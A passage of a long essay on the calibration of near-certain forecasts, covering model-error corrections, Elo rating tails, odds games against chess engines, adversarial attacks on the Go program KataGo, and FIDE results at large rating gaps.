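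A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out most of the effect of the lithium-7 in the bomb, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

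An Elo forecast for a large rating gap could fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. The theory is that one number can describe a player's strength, the model is the curve that converts rating gaps into expected scores, and the calculation is the arithmetic. The choice of curve is the obvious weak point at large gaps.

Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues point out that the calculation had around 30 steps, and that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap, which went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. It treated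 the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who found the gap, corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument for a tiny probability can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes the second figure, P(X | not A), as well as the chance of a flaw.

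*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10^−40, that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that the argument behind such an estimate is wrong must be far greater than the estimate, so the figure is the probability of a disaster only if the argument is correct.

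The blogger Scott Alexander calls the model's own figure the confidence inside an argument, and the corrected figure the confidence outside it. One of his examples is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Doubt about the model pulls that probability towards the middle, because almost any other belief about the incumbent is less extreme. Someone who learned that the model was worthless would go back to what they believed before they saw it, which in a two-way race is something like 50%.

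By contrast, if Bob is one of a billion people who each hold one lottery ticket, doubts about how the organisers run the draw do not raise his chance above one in a billion. Even if someone fixed the draw, there is no reason to think they fixed it for Bob.

How much the correction matters therefore depends on what someone would believe about a contest without the argument. The table starts from a model in which the weaker side has a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

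| Weaker side's chance if the model is wrong | Total, if the model has a 1% chance of being wrong | Total, if the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

A figure of 5% is much too high for a club player facing Stockfish, because even if the Elo formula turned out to be worthless, we would still have the long record of human losses to chess programs. It may be too low for two armies that have new weapons and have never fought each other.

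A separate argument for the same conclusion can considerably reduce the chance of error. In their 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano first argued that any such black holes would evaporate. Any that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would have revealed any danger long ago. If that was also wrong, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar ones produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments that each have an independent 1% chance of failing will all fail together one time in a million. The calculation doesn't hold if the arguments share a source of error, as when three analysts all extrapolate from the same rating curve.

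Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may contain a mistake and show that this changes little. Suppose a reader thinks it 90% likely that the correction is misguided and the model's figure should stand. In the worked example, the reader's estimate would then be 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 20,000, which is still 50 times the model's figure.

### Objections to the correction

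*Advancing Certainty*, an essay by a blogger who writes as komponisto, argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. The belief that a model may be wrong needs reasons, like any other belief. "Science has been wrong before" is a poor reason once scientists know what went wrong. Physicists have known about radioactive heating for more than a century, so Kelvin's error is little reason to doubt their estimates now. Komponisto also thinks that Yudkowsky's test of making a million equally confident statements misleads people, because they imagine getting tired. He suggests they
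 instead imagine a computer using their model of the world to judge thousands of cases in a few seconds, then count how many verdicts are wrong.

That answers the point about fatigue but not the one about unknown errors. Studying his predecessors' mistakes would not have told Kelvin about radioactivity. The physicists who assessed RHIC knew about Kelvin, and their safety case still had a gap. Komponisto has a stronger argument about the club player. Anyone who gives the player a 1% chance against Stockfish, despite so many human losses, should be able to say what might go wrong for the program.

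Another difficulty with the million-statements test is that the result depends on how one chooses the statements. "Ticket number 1 will not win the lottery", "ticket number 2 will not win" and so on make a million statements with at most one error. A million claims that each need a different line of reasoning would surely contain many more errors, and "Infinite Certainty" notes that people who say they are 99% sure are wrong more than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could be right even 99.99% of the time across 10,000 claims like "53 is a prime number" if each claim called for a new method.

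*Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* argues that people can often justify probabilities extremely close to 1, though never exactly 1. For example, it is easy to check that 53 is prime. Its square root is less than 8, so if it had a factor other than 1 and itself, it would be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and it isn't. The essay also argues that Yudkowsky is inconsistent. He has written that a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider did. But he has also said that he could not make a million statements as solid as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Together, these remarks imply that he thought the collider's risk was below one in a million but could not justify saying so.

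Statements about contests are easy to produce but far from independent. "This challenger will not beat Stockfish today" would be right for perhaps a million challengers in a row. If someone then published an exploit, thousands of such statements could be wrong within a week. The earlier perfect record would not have helped anyone predict these failures, because all the statements relied on the same assumption.

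*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* raises another objection to the correction. It argues that knowing little about a subject is no reason to refuse to put a probability below, say, 10%, as people often do, because uncertainty is not evidence about the true frequency, which could be one in 100 or one in a million. The 5% in the worked example is open to this objection unless something supports it, such as a record of how often the weaker side won when similar models failed.

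The essay's main example, however, is a problem for people who are sure the favourite will win. Two satellites seem to be on course to collide. If the tracking data become very noisy, the calculated chance of a collision falls, because two satellites on nearly random paths will almost always miss each other. But the satellites are no safer. Commenters rightly replied that a low figure is correct for someone who knows nothing about the two paths. But one of them described a control room where the tracking data give a 70% chance that the satellites are safe, while a colleague who hasn't looked at the data says 99.9%, because satellites hardly ever collide. The higher figure sounds more certain although it uses less information. "Weaker sides hardly ever win" can mislead in the same way if the speaker hasn't looked at the two opponents.

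Critical rationalists, who hold that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, reject numbers like the 1% and the 5%. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* argues that a probability must be based on real or simulated data, or it only expresses the speaker's feelings. If one expert puts an event at 50%, another can put it at 0.00001%, and nobody learns anything from the exchange. Scott Alexander had argued that people cannot avoid such judgements. In his example, a president who learns that an alien craft is approaching would put the army on alert but not the banana plantations, because an attack seems more likely than a request for bananas. Critical rationalists reply that the president can think up options, ask advisers to criticise them and act on whichever survives the criticism, without assigning probabilities.

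This is a sensible way to choose between plans, but it doesn't help much with pricing a bet. If someone is offered 1,000 to 1 on an upset and cares only about the money, taking or refusing the bet amounts to judging whether the chance is above about one in 1,000. The 1 in 2,000 figure comes from two guesses, though, so the critical rationalists are right that it isn't a measurement. It shows only that the model's estimate of one in a million needs support from outside the model.

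This kind of humility does not make every long shot worth chasing. One reader of "Advancing Certainty" worried that it would. If nobody can make a million statements as safe as "I will not win the lottery" without an error, the reader reasoned, then nobody can justify refusing to play, because the jackpot is more than a million times the price of a ticket. Another reader replied that a mistake in calculating the odds does not turn a losing ticket into a winning one, so someone who loses faith in the calculation should go back to the ordinary expectation that tickets lose. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the complaint that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two fears cancel out.

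Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to a style of argument about the far future that he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. The arguer gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence, then relies on the size of the stakes. Thorstad replies that anyone can make up rival claims, for instance that a dictator named Carol will torture everyone for a very long time. Most of these claims must have tiny probabilities, because they cannot all be true. For the same reason, no fixed minimum chance of winning can apply to every entrant in every contest. In a tournament with 1,000 entrants, the chances of winning add up to 100%, so they cannot all be at least 1%, which would total at least 1,000%. This argument is weaker when there are only two sides, since one can have a 1% chance and the other 99%.

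Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticises, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible. He argues that Thorstad cannot treat his own low figures as the default and demand arguments only from the other side. The same applies when two people dispute the chance of an upset, one starting from 5% and the other from one in a million.

Some thinkers have proposed ignoring very small probabilities. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet set the threshold at around one in 100,000 and Émile Borel at one in a million. An upset with a 1 in 2,000 chance is too likely to ignore under either threshold. If the model's estimate of one in a million were right, Condorcet's threshold would allow someone to ignore the upset, so the decision could depend on whether anyone had corrected that estimate.

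### What makes near-certainty reasonable

A near-certain "never" is easiest to defend when someone knows why the weaker side loses. In noughts and crosses, the explanation is complete, and it can be established without playing any games. For Stockfish, it is less complete but still good. The program searches so many positions that it will exploit nearly all of the several mistakes a club player makes in every game. An explanation also shows where to look for exceptions. If Stockfish wins because it searches further ahead, a challenger should look for positions where searching further doesn't help.

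The trials should also be numerous and varied. Ten thousand games with the same opening reveal little about other openings. Trials are more informative if they also test the explanation under conditions where upsets are common enough to count. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of rare disasters correctly predicts smaller, more frequent ones. Similarly, a rating curve that predicts one win in a million at a large gap also predicts how often weaker players win at gaps of 200 and 400 points, and anyone can compare those predictions with actual results. A mismatch would discredit the curve, though a match would not show which curve is right at 2,000 points.

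Losses are also much stronger evidence when the losers had time, money and a good reason to search for weaknesses. Suppose one challenger in 1,000 knows a line that beats the program nine times out of ten. If 100 challengers come forward at random, there is a 91% chance that all of them will lose. An observer might then put the next challenger's chance of winning at 1% or less, which would be a good estimate for a random challenger but far too low for one who knows the line. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that risk assessments use a "red" team to try to demonstrate the danger and a "blue" team to make an objective assessment.

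A "never" is also easier to justify when the set of possible moves is closed. A chess player cannot bring an extra queen or attack at night, so an analyst knows what kinds of surprise are possible, even if there are far too many games to examine. An organiser can list and guard against the chances that remain outside the rules, such as a power cut or a hidden earpiece. In a war or a business rivalry, nobody can list all the options. "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities" notes that even a die may land on its edge or be hit by a meteor as it falls, and it considers a special symbol for all the possibilities one has not thought of. Those possibilities hardly matter for a die, but they may account for most of a weaker army's chance of winning if it has a year to prepare.

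The club player's next game against Stockfish meets these conditions about as well as any contest between a person and a much stronger opponent. The moves are limited, the reason for the program's strength is clear, and far better players have tried to win and failed. Giving him a chance above one in 1,000 would be hard to defend. One in a million may well be right, but that estimate still relies on the far end of a rating curve.

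## Experiments with handicapped and exploitable game programs

Nobody can play enough ordinary games against Stockfish to measure a club player's chances directly, but experimenters can change the conditions until the weaker side wins a measurable share of games. Chess players have taken pieces away from the program. In Go, researchers built a program that plays badly in general and trained it to find a flaw in one much stronger opponent. The weaker side won regularly in both, although chess programs have since improved enough to win many of the handicap games they would once have lost.

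### An amateur against Stockfish with pieces missing

In 2023, an amateur who estimated his strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale played a series of games against Stockfish 14, which started each game without some of its pieces. Chess players call this giving odds. At queen odds, for example, the stronger side starts without its queen. With all the pieces on the board, he would have had one chance in 1.3 million of winning, according to the Elo formula.

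| Missing from Stockfish's side | What happened | The reader's forecast for a single game |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins and 1 loss | 1% |
| Both bishops | 2 wins and 2 losses | 0.2% |
| One rook | About 20 losses before a draw, then about 30 more games before the first win | 0.1% |
| One knight | Lost each of a few games | None |

His method was to avoid wild tactics, leave nothing undefended and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a queen counts nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave him with 27 against 18, increasing his lead from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to trap him with. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook usually spends the opening in its corner, and Stockfish had often won back most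 of the difference by the time he could use it.

The reader's forecast for queen odds was far too low. If the true chance of winning had been 1% a game, the probability of at least nine wins in ten games would have been about one in 10^17. The forecast for two-bishop odds implied about one chance in 42,000 of winning at least two games out of four. The rook forecast of 0.1% a game implied about a 5% chance of at least one win in 50 games, so the result is evidence against that forecast but does not refute it.

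The reader explained that they had pictured a chess program rated 1100 making its normal moves. The human instead chose a plan to suit the handicap, which his rating did not reflect. Stockfish's neural network had no training on games that begin without a queen, so nobody knew how well it would judge such positions. The reader concluded that if these factors had helped the human, overcoming a real gap in skill would take more extra material than the experiment suggested.

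This was a model error of the kind Ord and colleagues describe, and it affected all ten games at once. If the reader had allowed a 5% chance that their picture of the contest was wrong, and a 50% chance of a human win in each game in that case, their forecast for a single game would have risen only from 1% to about 3.5%. But their probability for nine or more human wins in ten would have risen from one in 10^17 to about one in 1,900.

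Other handicap games suggest that Stockfish played far below its rating. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has given many students knight odds, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but much less to weaker players, who soon lose a piece themselves. By his estimate, a player rated 1400 can give a knight to one rated 1100 and break even, which makes the knight worth about 300 rating points at that level. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* values a pair of bishops at 7 points and a knight at 3, so two bishops would be worth perhaps 700 rating points to the amateur. He should then have broken even with a human rated about 1800, but he did so with a program rated around 3550. Four games are very few, and the values of handicaps may not simply add, but a discrepancy of 1,700 rating points is hard to explain by luck.

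### Playing perfectly and playing to exploit an opponent

Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. This works well when the pieces are equal, because a move that is safe against the best reply is safe against any other. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it picks the one a perfect opponent would need longest to refute, which may be easy for a human to answer. One player noticed that in endgames Stockfish was losing, its king often ran away to delay checkmate as long as possible, when staying to help the defence would have caused him more trouble.

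Suppose a program a queen down can choose between a solid move and a trap. The solid move leaves it with a 5% chance of winning. The trap leaves it with a 1% chance if the opponent finds the one correct reply, and 60% if he misses it. A program that takes the correct reply for granted compares 5% with 1% and plays the solid move. But if this opponent misses the reply 30% of the time, the trap gives the program a chance of

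0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% = 18.7%

or nearly four times as much. Strong human players do this by instinct. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once played a long run of fast online games in which he deliberately gave up his queen every time, and he still reached a rating of 2500 on chess.com.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program about as strong as Stockfish, taught it to play this way in several steps. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* says they began with contempt, a setting that makes a program play as if its opponent were weaker. This setting helped, but the ordinary networks still misjudged positions with several pieces missing. According to the developers, the networks did worst without bishops and seemed to evaluate some positions as though the bishops were still on the board.

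Developers next trained networks for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the team had Leela play at knight odds against a program that imitated strong human players, then trained a new network on those games. The network could therefore learn which positions strong humans tend to mishandle. In an unofficial knight-odds match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move for each player, the new network won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result by a program at this handicap and time limit was Komodo Dragon's combined score of three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three matches against grandmasters.

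In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) then changed how the program looks ahead. Leela normally explores many lines of play and, for both sides, spends more effort on the moves that have turned out well so far. The longer it searches, the closer the replies it expects from its opponent come to best play, even if the real opponent would never find them.

Search-contempt leaves the program's own half of the search alone and limits the opponent's half. Once the program has examined an opponent's choice N times, it freezes the shares of attention that the replies have received. From then on, it treats each share as the probability of that reply:

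P(reply) = (visits to that reply among the first N) / N

If N is 40 and the program has looked at the correct reply 28 times and at a blunder 12 times, it will keep giving the blunder a 30% chance, even if further search clearly shows that the move loses. The trap in the example above therefore keeps its value. In spring 2025, the developers used a limit of 40 at queen odds, which they estimated would represent an opponent for whom the handicap was fair.

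Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In this test, increasing the search from 800 positions to 20,000 reduced the wins with ordinary search from 35% to 25%, although searching more normally makes a chess program stronger. The deeper search found the refutations of the program's own traps, so the program stopped setting them. With search-contempt, the program used the extra search to find better traps. The opponent in this test was not a person, but Joshi reports that the Leela programs also gained about 150 rating points against people online after adopting the method.

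Some of the improvement does not depend on human weaknesses. When a forum member suggested that Leela's tricks would fail against other programs, Kaufman disagreed. He argued that a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. The amateur's plan against Stockfish applied the same principle to the side that is ahead, which benefits from even exchanges.

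### The Leela odds programs against masters

Kaufman supplies the computers for the odds programs and tunes their settings. In March 2025, shortly after the switch to search-contempt, he estimated how strong a person had to be to break even against the programs. His estimates are for games with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move, and they use blitz (fast chess) ratings from Lichess, the website where the programs play.

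| Leela's handicap | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Queen, with Leela playing Black | 2400 |
| Queen, with Leela playing White | 2550 |
| Rook, with Leela playing Black | 3000 |
| Rook, with Leela playing White | 3050 |
| Knight | 3200 |

Only a few people had ratings above 3000 on this scale, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, was at 3131. Kaufman concluded that even Carlsen would lose a match at this speed to a program that began without a knight. He recalled that ten years earlier the best program was about level with typical grandmasters at knight odds in blitz, and that people would have taken talk of queen odds as a joke.

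Kaufman has an interest in the project's success, but anyone can look up the games on Lichess, and the results against top players fit his estimates. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura won one game at knight odds, drew two and lost 13. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Two months later Nakamura lost again at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

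In all of those games, each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Slower games have gone better for the humans, though not always well. In January 2025, the former American champion Joel Benjamin, then 60 and rated 2473, played Leela at knight odds with 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the score as 4.5 to 3.5 in Benjamin's favour. He won the first two games by steering them into closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which chess programs have long handled poorly.

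The largest test at a slow time limit took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and played for prize money in a club room, where cheating was easier to rule out. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. At rook odds it won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166. A player starting with equal pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to score as well against them.

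That figure for Leela's performance has a wide 95% range, roughly 2220 to 2460 if the 31 games are treated as independent. Many of the humans were also between 12 and 23 years old and improving fast, so their official ratings may have been too low. The event showed that an extra rook and hours to think do not guarantee a strong club player, or even a master, a win against a program that can exploit mistakes. All five human winners played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with over 90%.

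Leela Chess Zero also compares these games with 59 fast games at rook odds against members of the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine, a performance of about 2909. At the same handicap, extra thinking time for the humans lowered the program's performance by almost 600 points. On the logistic curve, a 600-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 32. A claim that a master "can never" beat the program at rook odds must therefore specify a time limit. For slow games, the report estimates that an International Master rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. The second estimate depends heavily on other events, because the Jerusalem tournament included only two games at knight odds, both won by Leela.

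In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games against a program that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them played with three minutes per player and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Titled players played more than 400 games on those terms before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He had a losing score on the first day but finished ahead, 20 to 14. The next best, the International Master Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25. A second challenge, in which Leela started without either of its knights, opened on 21 March.

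In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because people make blind errors in fast games, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect when people have more time. He accepted that the program's rating would fall by several hundred points in slow games. Another forum member pointed out that a program starting from a lost position cannot win or draw unless the human makes a mistake. This is also true of an ordinary game in which the weaker player starts with a theoretical win, and the results measure how often people make such mistakes.

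They also affect how to judge the failed forecasts about the 2023 amateur. Leela Chess Zero rates the program between 2000 and 2700 at queen odds, depending on the time limit. The amateur's Lichess ratings were 1600 for slower games and 1200 for blitz. If these ratings are comparable, he would score about 9% in slower games against a version rated 2000, and about 0.04% at blitz against Kaufman's break-even figure of 2550. The reader's forecast of 1% lies between these two estimates. It was badly wrong about Stockfish, but it may have been about right for a program that plays well without a queen.

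### How researchers trained an adversary for KataGo

A human who plays Leela at odds starts with extra material. In Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gave the weaker side time to study its opponent instead of extra stones.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo, the target, was the strongest publicly available Go program. An early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo had improved greatly since then.

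KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised form of this training ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because each copy learns to cover any weakness the other finds. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any program to learn perfect play. KataGo therefore had to have flaws, but it was unclear whether anyone could find one with reasonable effort.

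They called their attacking program the adversary and KataGo the victim. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but it could consult a copy of KataGo's network about any position, as anyone can, because KataGo is free to download. It could not read the numbers inside the network, and KataGo did not learn from the games.

The adversary started with a random network and trained by playing many games against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Search-contempt works on a similar principle, but it uses a rough model of a fallible opponent instead of the opponent's actual network.

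An adversary that loses every game learns very slowly, so the researchers first trained it against a weaker version of KataGo from partway through KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the newest KataGo network playing without search. Even without search, KataGo was about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. The adversary staked out one corner of the board and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove such hopeless stones at the end, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, they stay on the board and keep the territory around them from counting. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points. Training the adversary took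 20.4 days of work on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers closed this loophole with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule barely affected its general play: against the original, the repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with search. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, which found a flaw in KataGo's actual play.

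The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a closed ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not rescue the group in time, and the adversary captures all of it with one more move, which usually decides the game.

| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | With the passing rule | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 positions | With the passing rule | 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) |
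| 10 million positions | Original | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions a move, and they report that the adversary won more than 97% of games overall against KataGo at superhuman settings. Searching 10 million positions a move lowered the adversary's win rate, but KataGo still lost most of the games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That is at most about 2,200 processor-days, which is still well beyond what a casual opponent would use.

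The adversary never became good at Go. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture, in which such cycles should become rare among the strongest players. The adversary ranks far below the top by any ordinary rating, but the picture does not predict that a program ranked so low could beat one ranked so high.

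The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts studied its games, learned with some practice to make the ring themselves, and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary had needed thousands of processor-days to find the flaw. The experts probably had an easier task, because they already knew Go and only had to learn to exploit a known flaw.

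Another team used a similar method to attack a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi. According to Wang and colleagues, the team's attacking program won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions a move, which probably made it as strong as a top-200 professional. KataGo's weakness was therefore not simply the result of carelessness by its developers.

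### Attempts to repair the flaw

The passing trick was easy to fix because a short rule could describe the mistake exactly. More search also helped KataGo defend against it. When KataGo searched eight positions a move, a version of the first adversary that modelled this search exactly won 88% of games, while a version that needed less compute and modelled only KataGo's move preferences before search won 15%.

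Nobody has found a comparable rule for the ring. Closed loops of stones also form in good games of Go, so a program cannot avoid them all and has to judge which ones are in danger. Wang and colleagues report that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

Tom Tseng, one of the same group, and several colleagues tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to train KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the flaw. The second was to alternate, over many rounds, between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from the original's design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

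This result bears on how much the stronger side can learn from an upset. KataGo's developers knew that it could lose, had records of the losing games and understood roughly what went wrong. With that knowledge they could stop one particular line of play but could not remove the underlying weakness. In each test, though, the researchers froze the defended program and then gave a new adversary as long as it needed. A defender that kept learning during the match might have done better.

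KataGo's main developer has described a training method that avoids some of this trouble when preparing a program for weaker opponents. In some practice games, one copy of KataGo may search up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both are told of the difference. The stronger side learns to make the game complicated, while the weaker side learns to keep it simple. Because both use the same network, each soon learns to counter any specific trick that works too well for the other, which leaves general skill at using an advantage. An adversary trained against a frozen opponent can rely on a single trick for ever, because the opponent never learns to counter it.

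### What repeated trials against a fixed opponent can show

The weaker side in these experiments could play again after losing. If the 2023 amateur had stopped after 20 games at rook odds, he would have reported no wins. His one win in about 50 games suggests a 2% chance per game, and a player with that chance will lose 20 in a row about two times in three. By the rule of three, 20 losses rule out only chances above about 15%. He could keep playing because losing had no consequences for him. He finally won when a lucky opening let him exchange most of the pieces.

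Repeated play also lets people learn an opponent's habits. The knight-odds version of Leela follows many standard openings, and one player found that it gets into trouble in sharp ones where the position opens quickly. He wrote that anyone patient enough could work out a decisive advantage by trial and error. Xiong said that many earlier fast games against the queen-odds program had helped him win the 2026 prize. In the discussion of Nakamura's defeat at rook odds that followed Kaufman's report, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 said he had played 14 games under the same conditions by locking the pawns together, moving his king back and forth, and waiting for Leela to repeat moves. He drew five games and lost nine, for a score of 2.5. The Elo formula predicts that he would score less than a tenth of a point in total against an opponent at Kaufman's break-even level of about 3000. He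 won no games, though, so his method succeeded only if avoiding defeat is enough.

A win in a prize challenge can also overstate a typical entrant's chances. Many players entered the 2026 event, some tried again after failing, and Kaufman stopped the contest when one succeeded. As with eight billion people playing Stockfish once each, somebody may succeed even if every entrant's chance is small. Xiong's result shows that at least one person could beat the program over a few dozen games, but it is a poor guide to a grandmaster's chances in a single match. The other entrants' failures are better evidence of those chances.

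Practice helps a weaker player much less when its opponent changes between games. The Leela team updates the programs' openings and networks, so a line that wins in March may not work in June. The weaker player also has little chance to experiment when the two sides meet only once or a handful of times, as Lee Sedol and AlphaGo did in 2016. It may still succeed if it can practise in advance on a copy of its opponent, as the KataGo adversary did. Without the copy, the adversary would have had to discover the ring during the match, starting from random moves.

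The rules of a board game restrict the stronger side as well as the weaker one. A commander who is short of troops might wait for reinforcements, but Leela could not delay the game until it had its queen back. An experiment in which the stronger side must fight immediately does not measure how well it would do if it could choose when to fight.

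## Results across large strength gaps in chess and sport

In the millions of tournament chess games that FIDE has on record, lower-rated players have scored better than the rating table predicts, and at the largest rating gaps they have scored several times the predicted figure. Part of that surplus comes from inaccurate ratings, and part of it consists of draws. In other sports, a long losing streak can end without any unusual cause, and bettors usually overestimate outsiders, which is the opposite of the rating table's error.

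### Expected and actual scores in FIDE games

Tournament directors used to send FIDE only each player's total score. Rule changes in 2006 and 2008 required them to report every game, which made it possible to check the rating table against results. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, has done this several times. In *The Elo rating system* (2011), he used 1.54 million games from October 2007 to August 2010, nearly all the games FIDE rated in that period. He grouped them by rating gap, with one group for each whole point, and compared the favourites' average score in each group with the expected score in the table.

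Favourites scored less than expected at almost every rating gap. With a 240-point lead, they scored about 76% in 3,180 games instead of the expected 80%. With a lead of exactly 400 points, they scored 88.2% in 836 games instead of the table's 92%, so their opponents took 11.8% of the points rather than 8%. Sonas found that the curve fitted the results well if he treated every gap as five-sixths of its official size. At gaps of 700 to 900 points, favourites typically scored between 98% and 100%, with some sign that nobody should expect more than 99%. Such games were scarce, and only 53 had a gap of exactly 700.

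Reducing the rating gap by one-sixth has little effect on the predicted odds between similar players, but the effect grows with the gap. At a gap of 2,000 points, it shortens the logistic curve's odds against the weaker player from 100,000 to 1 to about 15,000 to 1. Nobody has enough games between players that far apart to tell whether the correction holds.

The mismatch then grew. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, players with a 400-point lead scored 87% in 2008–2012 and 79% in 2021–2023. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) reports that players rated in the 1900s scored 86.6% in 22,150 games against players rated in the 1400s from 2017 to 2019. Against opponents rated in the 2600s, the players in the 1900s scored about 3%, while the table gives 1% for a 700-point gap.

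*Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023) gives figures for how the error changes with the rating gap. They cover games from 2010 and 2011, before the distortion was at its worst, in which a player rated 2200–2399 faced an opponent rated at least 412 points lower.

| Weaker player's rating | Games | Predicted score for weaker player | Actual score | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
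| 1800–1999 | 10,386 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 1.5 |
| 1600–1799 | about 10,000 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| 1400–1599 | 1,516 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4 |

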